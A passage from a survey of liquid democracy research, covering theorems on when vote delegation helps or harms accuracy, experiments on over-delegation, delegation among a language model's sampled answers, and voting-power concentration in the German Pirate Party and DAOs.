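The residents could refuse to delegate, but that would be a mistake in a town where their competence was 0.45 instead of 0.6. Direct voting there would be right only about 17% of the time, and delegating to the engineer would raise this to 70%. In both towns, each resident knows that their one contact is better informed. A local mechanism that uses only this information has to treat the two towns alike.

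Delegating less often does not solve the problem either. In a very large town whose residents have competence 0.51, direct voting would almost certainly be right. But suppose each resident delegates to the engineer with a probability of one in ten. When the engineer is wrong, the correct option gets only 51% of the nine tenths of votes cast directly, or about 46% of the total, and loses, so accuracy is back to 70%. The same can happen with any neighbourhood in which voters sometimes delegate, because a large network can contain many such voters who all share the same few better-informed contacts.

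### A stronger negative result

*A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy* (Caragiannis and Micha, 2019) reaches a more negative result than Kahng and colleagues did, even though it lets local mechanisms use how competent a voter's contacts are, not just which ones are more competent than the voter. Its network contains one adviser, followers who can delegate only to the adviser, and unconnected partisans, each of whom always votes the same way. The followers cannot tell how the partisans are split.

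Take 100 followers, each with competence 0.5, and an adviser with competence 0.6. The followers all have the same information, so a local mechanism can only set each follower's probability of delegating. Suppose it sets this probability to one half.

In one town, the correct option trails by 100 votes among the partisans, so it can win only with the votes of the adviser and all 100 followers. If every follower delegated, it would win 60% of the time. If only half delegated, it would almost never win, because the other 50 or so, each about as accurate as a coin toss, would all have to vote correctly. In another town, the correct option needs only 35 of the same 101 votes. Direct voting would be right more than 99% of the time, but the mechanism is right only about 61% of the time, because the correct option nearly always loses when the adviser is wrong. No single probability of delegating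 works well in both towns.

Caragiannis and Micha turn this into a general bound. If α is the smallest difference in competence that allows a delegation, then for every local mechanism there is a network and a set of competences for which

$$\max\{P_{\text{direct}},P_{\text{full}}\}-P_M\ge\tfrac12-\alpha-\delta,$$

where *P*<sub>full</sub> is the accuracy if every follower delegates and δ can be as small as one likes. When α is small, a local mechanism can therefore be almost 50 percentage points worse than one of two very simple alternatives. The proof involves no chains of delegation, so it also applies to ordinary proxy voting.

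Caragiannis and Micha also dispute the assumption that votes should only move to more competent people. Suppose that, of 101 voters, 50 are always wrong, another 50 are each right 99% of the time, and the last voter, whom those second 50 all know, is right 98% of the time. The correct option wins only if all 51 competent voters choose it, which happens 59% of the time under direct voting. If the second 50 delegate to the last voter, the group is right 98% of the time. Delegation helps here because it makes the 51 votes right or wrong together, whereas a single independent error is enough to lose a direct vote.

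*A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022) argues in response that such structures could exist but would be rare outliers within a much larger network. This may well be true of ordinary communities, but the argument depends on an assumption about what typical networks look like. The theorems describe the worst case and do not establish how often it occurs.

### When delegation usually works

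*In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) and its later published version (Berinsky and colleagues) examine what usually happens when voters delegate. In their models, a voter with competence *p<sub>i</sub>* delegates with probability *q*(*p<sub>i</sub>*). A voter who delegates chooses person *j* with probability proportional to φ(*p<sub>i</sub>*, *p<sub>j</sub>*). Voters don't have to know anyone's competence, but competence can influence whom they choose.

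Two conditions are enough for delegation to do no harm with high probability, meaning a probability that approaches one as the electorate grows. The largest voting weight must become a vanishing share of all votes, and delegation must raise the expected number of correct votes by at least a fixed fraction of the electorate. The first condition limits the influence of chance. If *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of voter *i* after delegation, then

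$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{correct votes})=\sum_i w_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)\le\frac{n\,w_{\max}}{4}.$$

With 10,000 voters and a largest weight of 100, the standard deviation is at most 500 votes, or 5% of the total. If one person holds every vote, it can reach 5,000 votes. When the largest weight is a small enough share of the total, chance rarely overturns the improvement that the second condition guarantees. Either direct voting was already going to lose, so delegation cannot make things much worse, or delegation puts the expected result safely above one half.

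Positive gain also requires that, in at least some cases, delegation raises average competence from slightly below one half to slightly above it. A large electorate that would almost always have been wrong is then almost always right.

Halpern and colleagues prove that three models of delegation meet these conditions whenever competence follows a continuous distribution.

In the upward model, everyone has the same probability *p* of delegating, and delegators choose at random among all the people more competent than themselves. To see how large the weights become, we can add the voters one at a time, starting with the most competent. Each newcomer either keeps their vote and starts a new group, or delegates to someone already present and joins that person's group. Early groups have an advantage because a newcomer is twice as likely to join a group with twice as many members. But because some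 newcomers start their own groups, each newcomer increases a group's expected size by a factor of only 1 + *p*/*t*, where *t* is the number of voters already present. The first group, which belongs to the most competent voter, reaches an expected size of roughly *n<sup>p</sup>*. Halpern and colleagues show that with high probability no group exceeds *n*<sup>δ</sup>, for some δ below one that depends on *p*.

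In the confidence-based model, less competent people are more likely to delegate, but they choose their delegates at random. If half the voters delegate, each person receives on average half a direct delegation, a quarter of a delegation at the next step back, and so on. Chains of delegation therefore soon end, and the largest number of votes held by one person grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of voters. Going from 10,000 voters to a million multiplies this logarithm by 1.5. Decisions improve because the people who vote directly are more competent than average. If competence is spread evenly between zero and one, and each person's probability of voting directly equals their competence, the average competence of those who vote directly is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for everyone.

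In the general continuous model, everyone again has the same probability *p* of delegating, but more competent people are more likely to receive votes. A very competent person may receive several direct delegations. Chains of delegation still die out because only a fraction *p* of voters delegate at each step, and the largest weight again grows logarithmically. The proof requires φ to be continuous and positive, which limits how much more attractive one person can be as a delegate than another.

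Laboratory tests, which the next section covers, support the behaviour that the second and third models assume. In all three models, however, the guarantee holds only for a sufficiently large electorate, which can mean a very large one. In the upward model with *p* equal to 0.5, the most competent of 10,000 voters gets about 113 votes on average, or 1.1%. If *p* is 0.9, the same person gets about 41%. In an electorate of a million, the share is still about 26%, and it does not fall below 1% until there are more than 10<sup>20</sup> voters. The decision may still be good, since this person is also the best informed, but the theorem does not guarantee it at these sizes.

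### Why the two sets of theorems disagree

The results do not contradict each other, because they make different assumptions.

| | Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia | Berinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible delegates | Only people the voter knows | Anyone |
| Competence | Fixed values, including unfavourable ones | Independent random draws from a continuous distribution |
| Choice of delegate | Always someone more competent | Random, with competence affecting the odds in two of the three models |
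| Loops | Impossible | Possible in two models, and everyone in a loop counts as wrong |
| Guarantee | Must hold on every large network | Holds with high probability |

The network makes the biggest difference. In the star network, all residents have the same single possible delegate. In Berinsky and colleagues' models, voters can choose anyone in the electorate, and their votes go to many different delegates.

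Most real networks lie between the two. Chatterjee and colleagues show that local mechanisms can work on several kinds of network where nobody is far better connected than everyone else. These include complete networks, random networks in which all voters have the same number of contacts, and networks that limit how many contacts a voter can have. In these mechanisms, a voter with enough better-informed contacts delegates to one of them at random. Chatterjee and colleagues also prove that delegation does no harm if the number of delegated votes stays well below the square root of the number of voters and nobody's competence is too close to zero or one. Among 10,000 voters with competence near one half, the number of correct votes varies by about 50 from chance alone, so delegating 20 votes seldom changes the result.

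All of these theorems assume a ground truth. *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, a survey by Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos, distinguishes this work from models in which voters have different preferences. It also notes that most research treats delegation as a single event, although in practice people vote on a series of issues and can change their delegates. Townspeople who saw their engineer make several mistakes could take their votes back, which might limit the damage over time but would not undo the first bad decision.

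### An allocator with data on the whole network

An AI allocator could easily lead to worse outcomes than those in Berinsky and colleagues' models. Suppose it ranks everyone by estimated competence and recommends the top person to every voter. If the voters accept, they form a star, with all their votes going to one delegate, even though each voter was free to choose anyone. Separate AI assistants built on the same model could produce the same result if each looked for the best delegate for its own user. In these theorems, weights stay small because people's choices are randomly scattered, and good individual advice can remove that randomness.

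But an allocator with data on the whole network can also limit how many votes any one person receives, which no local mechanism can do. Kahng and colleagues proved that this restores both properties, provided the cap grows more slowly than the square root of log *n*. This limit is very tight, since the square root of log *n* is only about 3.0 for 10,000 voters and 3.7 for a million, though the theorem does not give an exact cap for an electorate of a particular size. Berinsky and colleagues can let one person hold many more votes because delegation in their models always substantially raises average competence, which compensates for the concentration.

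In the first town, letting the engineer cast at most five votes would keep accuracy at about 98%. In the town where residents have competence 0.45, the same cap would raise accuracy only from 17% to 24%, whereas full delegation would raise it to 70%. A cap prevents the worst losses but can remove most of the benefit of delegation.

If the allocator knew everyone's competence, it could try to choose the best delegations for each town instead of applying one cap everywhere. Caragiannis and Micha show that even finding the best achievable accuracy to within 1/16 is NP-hard. A fast method that always worked would also give fast solutions to a huge family of problems for which no one knows any.

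Their proof uses a network in which one unconnected voter is always right and everyone else has competence 0.5. The best plan is to delegate all the other votes to two voters, so that each holds exactly half of them. The correct option then wins unless both of these voters are wrong, so the group is right 3/4 of the time. Any other arrangement is right at most 11/16 of the time. The network's delegation links make finding this equal split equivalent to solving a type of logic puzzle known to be NP-hard.

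Caragiannis and Micha ask why voters acting independently should succeed at a task that is so hard to coordinate. But voters only need delegations that improve on direct voting, not the best possible ones. Although the problem is hard in the worst case, some methods may also do well on ordinary networks. Still, the worst-case hardness means that more accurate data on competence would not by itself guarantee that an AI allocator finds the best delegations.

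An allocator could instead aim to keep weights even, which requires no data on competence. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) proposes that voters name several delegates they trust and an algorithm pick one. Minimizing the largest weight exactly is again NP-hard, and so is getting within a factor of half the base-2 logarithm of the number of people who vote directly. A fast algorithm can get within a factor of one plus the natural logarithm of that number.

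Letting voters name two possible delegates instead of one can greatly limit how much voting weight one person accumulates. Gölz and colleagues study a model in which people join one at a time and pick possible delegates at random from those already there. If each delegating voter names one person, the largest weight grows at least as fast as some fixed power of *n*, the number of voters. If each names two, it grows only as fast as log log *n*, which is about 2.6 for a million voters. A simple rule achieves this by picking whichever of the two carries less weight when the voter arrives. Voters also keep more control than under a ranking by competence, because their vote can only go to someone they named or to someone further along the chain of delegation from that person.

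### Splitting a vote

Part of the difficulty in choosing the best delegations comes from having to move whole votes. Zhang and Grossi (2021), in *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy*, let voters divide a vote among several delegates and keep part of it. If anyone can delegate to anyone and everybody's competence is known and at least one half, an allocator can quickly find the most accurate arrangement. It calculates each person's target weight by scaling the log-odds weights from the previous section to add up to *n*. People whose target weight is above one keep their whole vote. Everyone else keeps only their target weight and divides the rest of their vote among the people who need more.

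In the earlier group, two members have competence 0.9 and three have 0.6. The target weights are 1.96 for each strong member and 0.36 for each of the others. Each weaker member therefore keeps 0.36 of a vote and gives 0.32 to each strong member. With these weights, the group is right 92.7% of the time, the highest rate any weighting can achieve. If members can only delegate whole votes, the group is right at most 91.8% of the time, for instance when one weaker member delegates to a strong one.

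This works only if the vote count includes fractions of votes. Zhang and Grossi describe the shares as probabilities of delegating to each person, but an allocator that picked delegates at random with those probabilities and then moved whole votes could not do better than 91.8%.

Voters who can split their votes still need to coordinate. If all five members want the most competent delegate, they may all choose the same strong member, and the group is then right 90% of the time. Zhang and Grossi study this situation as a game in which each voter maximizes the accuracy of their own delegate, and they find that the option to split votes allows better outcomes but does not rule out the bad ones.

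A group can get the same relative weights without anyone holding another person's vote. Strnad examines partial abstention, in which people cast only part of their voting rights, and finds that it compares well with passing votes to others. If each of the three weaker members cast 0.18 of a vote and the strong members cast one each, the group would again be right 92.7% of the time. But partial abstention requires people to judge their own competence accurately and give up influence willingly. An allocator that made the reduction compulsory would be setting their weights.

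### When delegates make the same mistakes

Spreading votes across many delegates protects a group only if those delegates do not all make mistakes at the same time. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (*Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, 2026) study delegations that people make before public information arrives, such as an audit or a misleading report. The information makes some voters more reliable and others less so. They prove that delegating to people with higher average competence can then do lasting harm, even when everyone is free to delegate to anyone.

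Suppose 80% of a large electorate ignore public reports and always have competence 0.6. The other 20% follow the reports and have competence 0.95 when a report is sound and 0.35 when it is misleading. If the two are equally likely, the followers' average competence is 0.65, so they look like the better delegates. Under direct voting, the electorate's average competence is 0.67 when the report is sound and 0.55 when it is misleading, so the electorate is almost certain to be right in both cases. If the 80% spread their votes evenly among the 20%, the electorate is almost certain to be wrong whenever the report is misleading. Its accuracy falls from nearly 100% to about 50%, although no delegate holds more than about five votes.

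A cap on weights would not prevent this. Gilbert and colleagues' most cautious remedy allows delegation only to people who are more competent by a set margin whichever report arrives. Under that rule, nobody in this example would delegate. A less strict version accepts delegates who are better in one case and at most slightly worse in the other. It allows more delegation but can guarantee better decisions only with separate limits on weights.

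Both remedies require voters to already have reliable comparisons for each kind of report, and Gilbert and colleagues leave learning them to future work. An AI allocator would have to estimate how each person votes when the public evidence is misleading, and most people's records will contain few such cases.

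## Passing votes to delegates: what experiments found

Whether delegation improves a decision depends on how many people delegate and whom they choose. Experiments can measure both, which the theorems in the previous section had to assume. In the most tightly controlled experiment, people delegated their votes far more often than they should have, even though they knew exactly who the experts were.

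### How much delegation is best

*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) begins with a theorem that supports delegation. In its model, everyone wants the correct option to win. The group has one or more publicly known experts, who all have competence *p*, and at least two non-experts. Each non-expert's competence lies between one half and *p* and is known only to them. Non-experts can vote or delegate to a randomly chosen expert. Nobody can discuss the decision first.

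An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody would gain by departing alone. Mooers and colleagues prove that for any finite group of this kind, and any continuous distribution of competence, there is an equilibrium in which some people delegate and the group is right more often than under an equal-weight majority. The proof has three steps:

1. Everyone has the same goal, so the strategies that give the group its best chance must be an equilibrium. If one person could do better by changing, the whole group would do better too.
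2. Everyone voting is not an equilibrium. Someone whose competence is barely above one half adds little more than a coin toss and would help the group by giving the vote to an expert.
3. The best strategies must therefore include some delegation and beat everyone voting.

The theorem does not guarantee that people will reach this equilibrium. In a group with one expert of competence 0.7 and four non-experts whose competence is evenly distributed between 0.5 and 0.7, it is also an equilibrium for all four to delegate to the expert, because none of them can change the result alone. The group is then right 70% of the time, compared with 71.7% if everyone votes.

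In the better equilibrium, only people with competence below 0.543 delegate, which is about 22% of non-experts. The rate is low because two delegations are enough to give the expert three of the five votes, and so sole control. At that rate, the expert has sole control in about a fifth of decisions. If everyone with competence below 0.6 delegated, the expert would have it in more than two thirds, and accuracy would fall from 73.1% to 71.8%, which is almost the same as the accuracy when everyone votes.

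Poorly informed people can also abstain. This increases the expert's share of the votes too, but everyone who does vote still has one vote. The theorem's guarantee does not extend to abstention. In a group with an odd number of members, someone who is no better than a coin toss gains nothing by abstaining, because their vote matters only when the others are tied, and a coin toss then breaks the tie. Mooers and colleagues construct cases in which everyone voting beats every equilibrium with abstention. In other cases, abstention does better than delegation, as in the larger of the two groups they used in the laboratory:

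| | 5 people, 1 expert | 15 people, 3 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Best accuracy with delegation | 73.1% | 84.3% |
| Non-experts who should delegate | 22% | 16% |
| Best accuracy with abstention | 72.4% | 84.9% |
| Non-experts who should abstain | 40% | 40% |

The possible gains are small because some non-experts are nearly as good as the experts. If the expert in a group of five had competence 0.9 and the others were still between 0.5 and 0.7, either method could raise accuracy from roughly 79% to 90%, a relative gain of about 14%.

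### The laboratory experiment

Mooers and colleagues tested these predictions on 300 people, mostly students, who took part over Zoom. In each round, a computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box and sent each participant a private message naming one of the boxes. Participants learned the exact probability that their message was correct, which was 0.7 for experts and between 0.5 and 0.7 for everyone else. Non-experts could vote or delegate in some rounds, and vote or abstain in others. Each person played 40 rounds, and the computer regularly changed who the experts were.

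Non-experts delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as in the best equilibrium, but abstained about as often as the theory predicts. Those with competence of at least 0.65 were nearly as well informed as the experts and should always have voted, but in groups of five they delegated about 37% of the time and abstained 9% of the time. In groups of 15, they delegated 27% of the time and abstained 13% of the time.

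The effect on accuracy is harder to establish. Delegation and majority voting produced the same result in more than 70% of decisions, and none of the differences in overall accuracy were statistically significant. For a sharper comparison, Mooers and colleagues used bootstrapping, simulating the experiment 100,000 times with new groups drawn at random from their participants. On decisions where the two rules disagreed, majority voting was more accurate in 70% of repetitions for groups of five and 67% for groups of 15.

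Mooers and colleagues' most likely estimate for groups of five is that majority voting was right in about 54% of the decisions on which the rules disagreed, and the other rule in about 46%. The rules disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, so majority voting's overall advantage was roughly two percentage points. In their introduction, Mooers and colleagues write that majority voting was right more than two thirds of the time when the rules disagreed, but their detailed results show that this figure counts simulated experiments, not decisions. The result for groups of five also varied between the two versions of the experiment, with majority voting having the better record in 85% of repetitions in one version and only 55% in the other.

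Abstention did better: majority voting beat it in only 44% of repetitions for groups of five and 31% for groups of 15. The experiment is therefore fairly strong evidence that people delegate too much, but weaker evidence that doing so makes a group less accurate than if everyone had voted.

### The moving-dots experiment

Voters outside a laboratory rarely know exactly how competent anyone is. Seeing the numbers might also have encouraged people to delegate, since someone who sees 55% for themselves and 70% for an expert has an obvious reason to defer. Mooers and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment without showing participants the numbers.

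The experiment had 550 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each task, 300 dots appeared on a screen for one second. Some of the dots (5% in tasks for groups of 5 and 15, and 3% in those for groups of 125) moved together to the left or right, and the rest moved at random. Participants said which way they thought the coordinated dots were moving, then chose whether to vote. Half could delegate instead, and the other half could abstain.

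The software labelled the top-scoring fifth of each group as experts, based on the previous 40 tasks. An AI allocator might well choose delegates from recent records in the same way, but 40 tasks is a short record. For someone who is right about 60% of the time, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about eight percentage points. In the groups of 5 and 15, the labelled experts were right 63% of the time, only slightly more than the 58% for everyone else. Participants thought the experts were right 71% of the time.

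People again delegated much more often than they abstained, more than twice as often in groups of five and 60% more often in groups of 15. Their actual accuracy had little bearing on whether they delegated, and their beliefs about how they compared with the experts mattered much more.

Majority voting was the most accurate, followed closely by abstention, and delegation was the least accurate. The table shows how often majority voting was more accurate in simulated repetitions, again counting only decisions on which the rules disagreed.

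| Group size | Majority beats delegation | Majority beats abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 58% |
| 15 | 97% | 69% |
| 125 | 95% | 48% |

The last row is the least certain because each rule was tested with only one group of 125. In groups of five, the most likely split of disputed decisions between majority voting and delegation was again about 54% to 46%, so the larger percentages mainly reflect the much larger number of decisions in this experiment.

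Majority voting did well even though many voters were poor judges. In the groups of 125, the average participant was right 56% of the time and 12% of participants did worse than chance, yet the groups were right in 90% to 95% of tasks. Each voter who delegated removed some independent information from the group's decision and gave more weight to an expert whose judgment was slightly better.

### Why people delegate too much

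One possible explanation is that people are ashamed to abstain but see delegation as responsible. Mooers and colleagues doubt this, because shame should have made people abstain too little, and people in the laboratory abstained about as often as they should. Another possible explanation is that people delegate because they expect too many badly informed people to vote. But laboratory participants regularly saw how many others had delegated and hardly changed their behaviour, although anyone who expected others to delegate too much should have delegated less.

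Mooers and colleagues think it more likely that people compare themselves with the expert and forget about everyone else. With only two people, passing the vote to the better informed one would always be right. In a larger group, others make the same comparison, and if the expert is wrong, all the delegated votes are wrong too. Abstention may make people think about the rest of the group, because they have to ask who will decide if they don't vote. The high rate of delegation among well-informed people fits this explanation, but neither experiment tested it directly.

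### When people choose delegates they know

In both experiments, the software decided who the experts were and passed delegated votes to them. Berinsky and colleagues studied groups whose members had to identify the experts themselves. They recruited 168 people in six groups of 14 to 50, in settings such as classrooms and company workshops where people already knew one another.

Each task had eight yes-or-no questions on one topic, such as recognizing landmarks or predicting football results. Participants knew the topic but had not seen the questions when they decided whether to answer or name a delegate. They later answered the questions they had delegated, so Berinsky and colleagues could estimate everyone's competence and work out how the group would have done if everyone had voted. Participants earned nothing for correct answers.

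People delegated in 505 of 1,096 cases, with rates from 22% to 80% depending on the topic. Less competent people delegated more often. The fitted curve gives a delegation rate of about 60% at a competence of 0.43 and 36% at 0.88. More competent people were more likely to receive votes, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.17 (1 would be a perfect match). Some people delegated to others who knew less than they did.

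Votes were usually spread across several people. Only about 5% of those who voted directly received five or more delegations. It typically took about the square root of the group's size to hold half the votes, or seven people in a group of 50. Berinsky and colleagues found evidence of concentrated power in one of 32 combinations of group and topic. In one of the six groups, however, a single person received more than half the votes.

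Berinsky and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that delegation can make groups more accurate, but Mooers and colleagues point out that the improvement over majority voting was not statistically significant. There were only 32 combinations of group and topic, and each set of delegations applied to all eight questions, so one bad choice of delegate could affect several answers. The comparison also relies on answers people gave later to questions they had chosen to avoid. If they made less effort on these, direct voting would look worse than it was. Berinsky and colleagues checked how long people spent and considered the method sound.

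The study is therefore better evidence of how people delegate than of whether delegation improves decisions. People who know one another can find somewhat better-informed delegates without labels, and they usually choose different delegates. The study cannot show whether 505 delegations were too many, because the theory behind the laboratory experiment does not give a best rate of delegation for these groups.

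### Delegation among a language model's answers

AI systems can also delegate to one another. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that gives varying answers when it tackles the same question repeatedly. They used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, and collected 128 answers to each question. Their method works as follows:

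1. It divides the 128 answers into 16 groups of eight. Each group acts as one voter and supports its most common answer.
2. A group keeps more of its vote if its eight answers agree with one another.
3. It passes the rest to other groups, favouring those whose written reasoning is similar to its own.
4. Those groups keep and pass on votes in the same way until all the weight has settled on answers. The answer with the most weight wins.

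Delegation was right on 42.2% of questions, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote among the 16 groups. All of the difference came from 8,099 harder questions on which fewer than 12 groups agreed on any answer. On these, delegation was right and the majority wrong 366 times, and the reverse happened 185 times. No method that chooses among the groups' answers could have scored above 44.7%, because none of the groups had the correct answer to the other 55.3% of questions.

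Sakai and colleagues also derive a condition for when delegation overturns a majority. Suppose *k* groups support answer A and a smaller number, *m*, support B, with *n* groups in total. Let *r* be the ratio of the weight that one side passes on to the weight it keeps, and λ the share of the passed weight that goes to the other side. If all the groups on each side behave alike, B wins when

$$n\,(r_A\lambda_A-r_B\lambda_B)>k-m.$$

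In one philosophy question, ten groups supported a wrong answer and six supported the correct one. The ten kept an average of only 29% of their weight and passed 53% of the rest to the other side. The six kept 33% and passed 48% of the rest across. The left side of the condition comes to about 5.4, which exceeds the majority's lead of four, so the correct answer won. On harder questions where one of the two leading answers won, the condition correctly predicted which one 96.5% of the time.

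This condition does not depend on which answer is correct. In an engineering question, seven groups supported the correct answer and seven supported a wrong one, but the groups that were wrong were more internally consistent, so they kept more of their weight and delegation chose their answer. Sakai and colleagues also tried several ways of sending more weight to groups with higher quality scores. None improved the results, and 11 of the 25 settings they tested did significantly worse than delegation based on similarity alone.

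The gain over majority voting may partly reflect the scoring, which counted every tied majority vote as wrong even though a coin toss would have got some of those questions right. The paper also reports no result for a simpler method that gives more weight to internally consistent groups without passing votes on. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from delegation. The voters were also samples from one small model, so the result may not carry over to AI delegates that represent different people or use different models.

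### What this means for an AI that recommends delegates

None of these experiments included an AI that recommends delegates to people, so any lesson for such a system is an inference. The laboratory experiment suggests that better recommendations would not stop people from delegating too much. Participants already knew who the experts were and how often they were right, which is all the information a perfect recommender could provide. Finding better experts would make each delegation more valuable, but people would still not know how many others were about to delegate.

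Recommending the same top-ranked person to everyone could also create the kind of star network described in the previous section. Even the order of a list may push votes towards the same few people. In *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, Hall advises DAOs not to sort delegates by how many votes they already hold, because this encourages votes to clump. Hall is a political economist at Stanford and an adviser to a16z crypto, which invests in blockchain projects.

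An allocator that sees all the requests to delegate could ration them. Suppose that in the laboratory's groups of five, it let the expert receive only one extra vote and asked everyone else to vote for themselves. If everyone with competence below 0.6 asked to delegate and the allocator picked one of them at random, the group would be right 73.1% of the time, as in the best equilibrium, compared with 71.8% without the limit. Even if all four non-experts asked to delegate, the group would be right 72% of the time with the limit and 70% without it. These figures assume that people whose requests are refused follow their own information, but in the laboratory about 10% of votes went against the voter's message, mostly when the message was unreliable.

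The right limit depends on how much better the expert is. If the expert had competence 0.9 and the other four had 0.6, the same limit would lower accuracy from 90% to 86.4% when everyone wanted to delegate. The allocator would therefore still need good estimates of competence, and it could easily set the wrong limit if it relied on short records like those in the moving-dots experiment. The allocator could also advise the least informed people to abstain, which worked better than delegation in both of Mooers and colleagues' experiments.

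## How voting power concentrates and how it can be limited

An allocator has to measure how much influence a person gains through delegation before it can limit that influence, and the number of votes a person holds is a poor measure. Suppose three shareholders hold 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Any two can pass it and nobody can pass it alone, so the shareholder with 2 votes is as powerful as the others. If they held 3, 1 and 1 votes and a proposal needed 3, the first shareholder would decide every proposal alone.

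### Measuring power

The Banzhaf index is the probability that a person's vote decides the outcome if everyone else votes by tossing a coin. For a group *N* of *n* voters,

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big].$$

Here *C* is a possible set of other people voting in favour, and *v* is 1 if a set has enough votes to win and 0 if it does not. In the first example, each shareholder decides the result when exactly one of the other two is in favour. That happens in two of the four possible cases, so all three have an index of 0.5. In the second example, the indices are 1, 0 and 0.

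In larger groups, a voter's power can grow faster than their number of votes. Suppose one voter holds 10 votes and 91 others hold one each. The large holder has about 10% of the votes but decides the outcome about 71% of the time, while an ordinary voter decides it about 5% of the time. The large holder therefore has ten times as many votes as an ordinary voter but nearly 15 times as much power.

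The standard index gives delegators no power, because they cast no ballot. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (Zhang and Grossi, 2020) extends the index to include delegators. In this version, a group can use a member's vote only if the group also contains the delegate who finally casts it and everyone in the delegation chain between them. Suppose there are four voters and a proposal needs three votes to pass. If three of the voters delegate directly to the fourth, the fourth has an index of 0.5 and each delegator has 0.25.

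If the first person delegates to the second, the second to the third and the third to the fourth, the fourth person's index falls to 0.25. The second and third people have the same index, since the fourth needs both of them to win. The first person has no power, because the other three have enough votes on their own. The fourth person holds four votes in both cases, so counting votes would not show the difference.

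Researchers often summarize concentration with the Gini coefficient, which adds up the differences between every pair of voters. For weights *w<sub>i</sub>* with average $\bar w$, it is

$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|w_i-w_j|}{2n^2\bar w}.$$

The Gini coefficient of voting weights is zero when everyone has the same weight and approaches one when a single member of a large group holds all of it. It measures inequality of weight, which can differ from inequality of power. Under majority rule, a member with weight 3 decides every vote against two members with weight 1, yet this group's coefficient is 0.27. The coefficient is higher, at 0.31, for weights of 49, 49 and 2, where any two members can outvote the third. An AI allocator instructed to keep the coefficient low could therefore leave one person in control.

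The coefficient also depends on which members the researcher includes. If the hydrologist on the flood committee holds six of the ten votes and four other members cast their own, the coefficient is 0.70 across all ten members but 0.40 among the five who vote.

### Super-voters in the German Pirate Party

*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed the German Pirate Party's LiquidFeedback records from August 2010 to November 2013. The platform's 13,836 users made 14,964 delegations and cast about half a million votes on 6,517 proposals. Most voters received no delegations, but 38 had more than 100. The Gini coefficient of delegations received rose over time, as small groups who delegated to one another gave way to a few "super-voters" who did not delegate back. According to a *Der Spiegel* article that Gölz and colleagues cite, one super-voter's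 "vote was like a decree", although he held no party office.

Kling and colleagues distinguish potential power from exercised power. A voter has potential power over a proposal if it would pass with their support and fail with their opposition. The voter exercises that power if the result would have been different without them. Potential power grew roughly in proportion to voting weight, but voters exercised only about a third of it on average.

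Kling and colleagues conclude that super-voters used their power "wisely", which is generous. A super-voter who decided votes by coin toss would reverse the others' result half the time, so a reversal rate of one third suggests only moderate restraint. Kling and colleagues think this restraint came partly from social pressure, since all votes were public and delegators could withdraw their votes at once. An AI delegate would not feel that pressure, though people could still withdraw their votes.

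When Kling and colleagues removed every delegated vote from the count, 84.9% of the results stayed the same. This shows what would have happened if the delegators had been absent, but not if they had voted themselves. Their delegates were rough substitutes at best, since before a delegation, the delegator and delegate had agreed on 61% of the proposals on which both voted, compared with 51% for a random pair.

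The Banzhaf index underestimated the super-voters' potential power because it assumes that members vote independently and are equally likely to approve or reject a proposal. On average, members approved about 71% of proposals, and a proposal typically needed two thirds of the votes. Results were therefore often close to the threshold, where a large block of votes matters most. Under the index's assumption, support among thousands of voters would almost never come near two thirds. Kling and colleagues got much better predictions from an index that assumes voters share a similar opinion of each proposal and lean towards approval. An allocator that monitors concentration would need records of how people actually vote.

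### Concentration in DAOs

Hall and Sho Miyazaki studied 18 DAOs from 2021 to 2023, with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. Token holders delegated only about 17% of voting power, and much of it went to a few popular delegates. Delegates voted on just 33% of proposals on average. Hall points out that even the most powerful delegates tended to hold a small fraction of all tokens. They had a large share of the votes cast mainly because so many tokens went unused.

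More recent figures look more extreme. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined delegations in 52 DAOs listed on Tally, a platform for DAO voting. The largest delegate held a median of about 42% of delegated voting power, and the ten largest together a median of about 98%. In about two thirds of the DAOs with usable data, the largest delegate could alone meet the quorum, the minimum number of votes that a valid decision needs. Madhwal and colleagues note that this does not prove that the delegate controls the DAO, and that other voters can still oppose a proposal.

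The two studies covered different DAOs and measured different things, so their figures do not show that concentration rose after 2023. If holders delegate 17% of tokens and one delegate receives 42% of those, that delegate can vote with about 7% of all tokens. That is a majority of the votes cast if only 12% of all tokens take part.

Messias and Ide (2025) note in *Fairness in Token Delegation* that token ownership is often highly unequal, with early investors, foundations and large funds holding much of the supply. Some of the concentration of voting power in DAOs therefore comes from wealth, since one large investor can give a delegate more votes than thousands of small holders can. In the Pirate Party, every member started with one vote, so its super-voters gained their extra votes only through delegation. This makes the party's experience a better guide to what an allocator might do in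 a polity or a membership organization.

### Votes that people can take back

Grossi and Nitsche (2026) argue in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* that counting the delegations a person has received may overstate their influence. They base this on the design of LiquidFeedback, which Nitsche helped to develop. A delegation there stays in force by default, but members who vote directly on an issue suspend their own delegation for that issue and also cast any votes that would have passed through them to their delegate.

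A vote from someone *d* steps away therefore reaches the delegate only if that person and everyone in between choose not to vote. If each person votes directly with probability *p*, a delegate who votes can expect to cast

$$E=1+\sum_i(1-p)^{d_i}$$

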